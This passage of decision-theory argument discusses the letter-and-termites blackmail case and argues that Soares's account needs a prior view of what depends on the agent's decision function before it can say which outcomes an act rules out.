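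This answer relies on a prior view about what her payment can affect and which facts she should hold fixed, because whether an act is inconsistent with an outcome depends on what else one assumes. If the agent assumes that she has received the letter, Soares's account implies that she controls the termites, which he denies. She therefore needs to know what depends on her function before she can tell which outcomes she can rule out.
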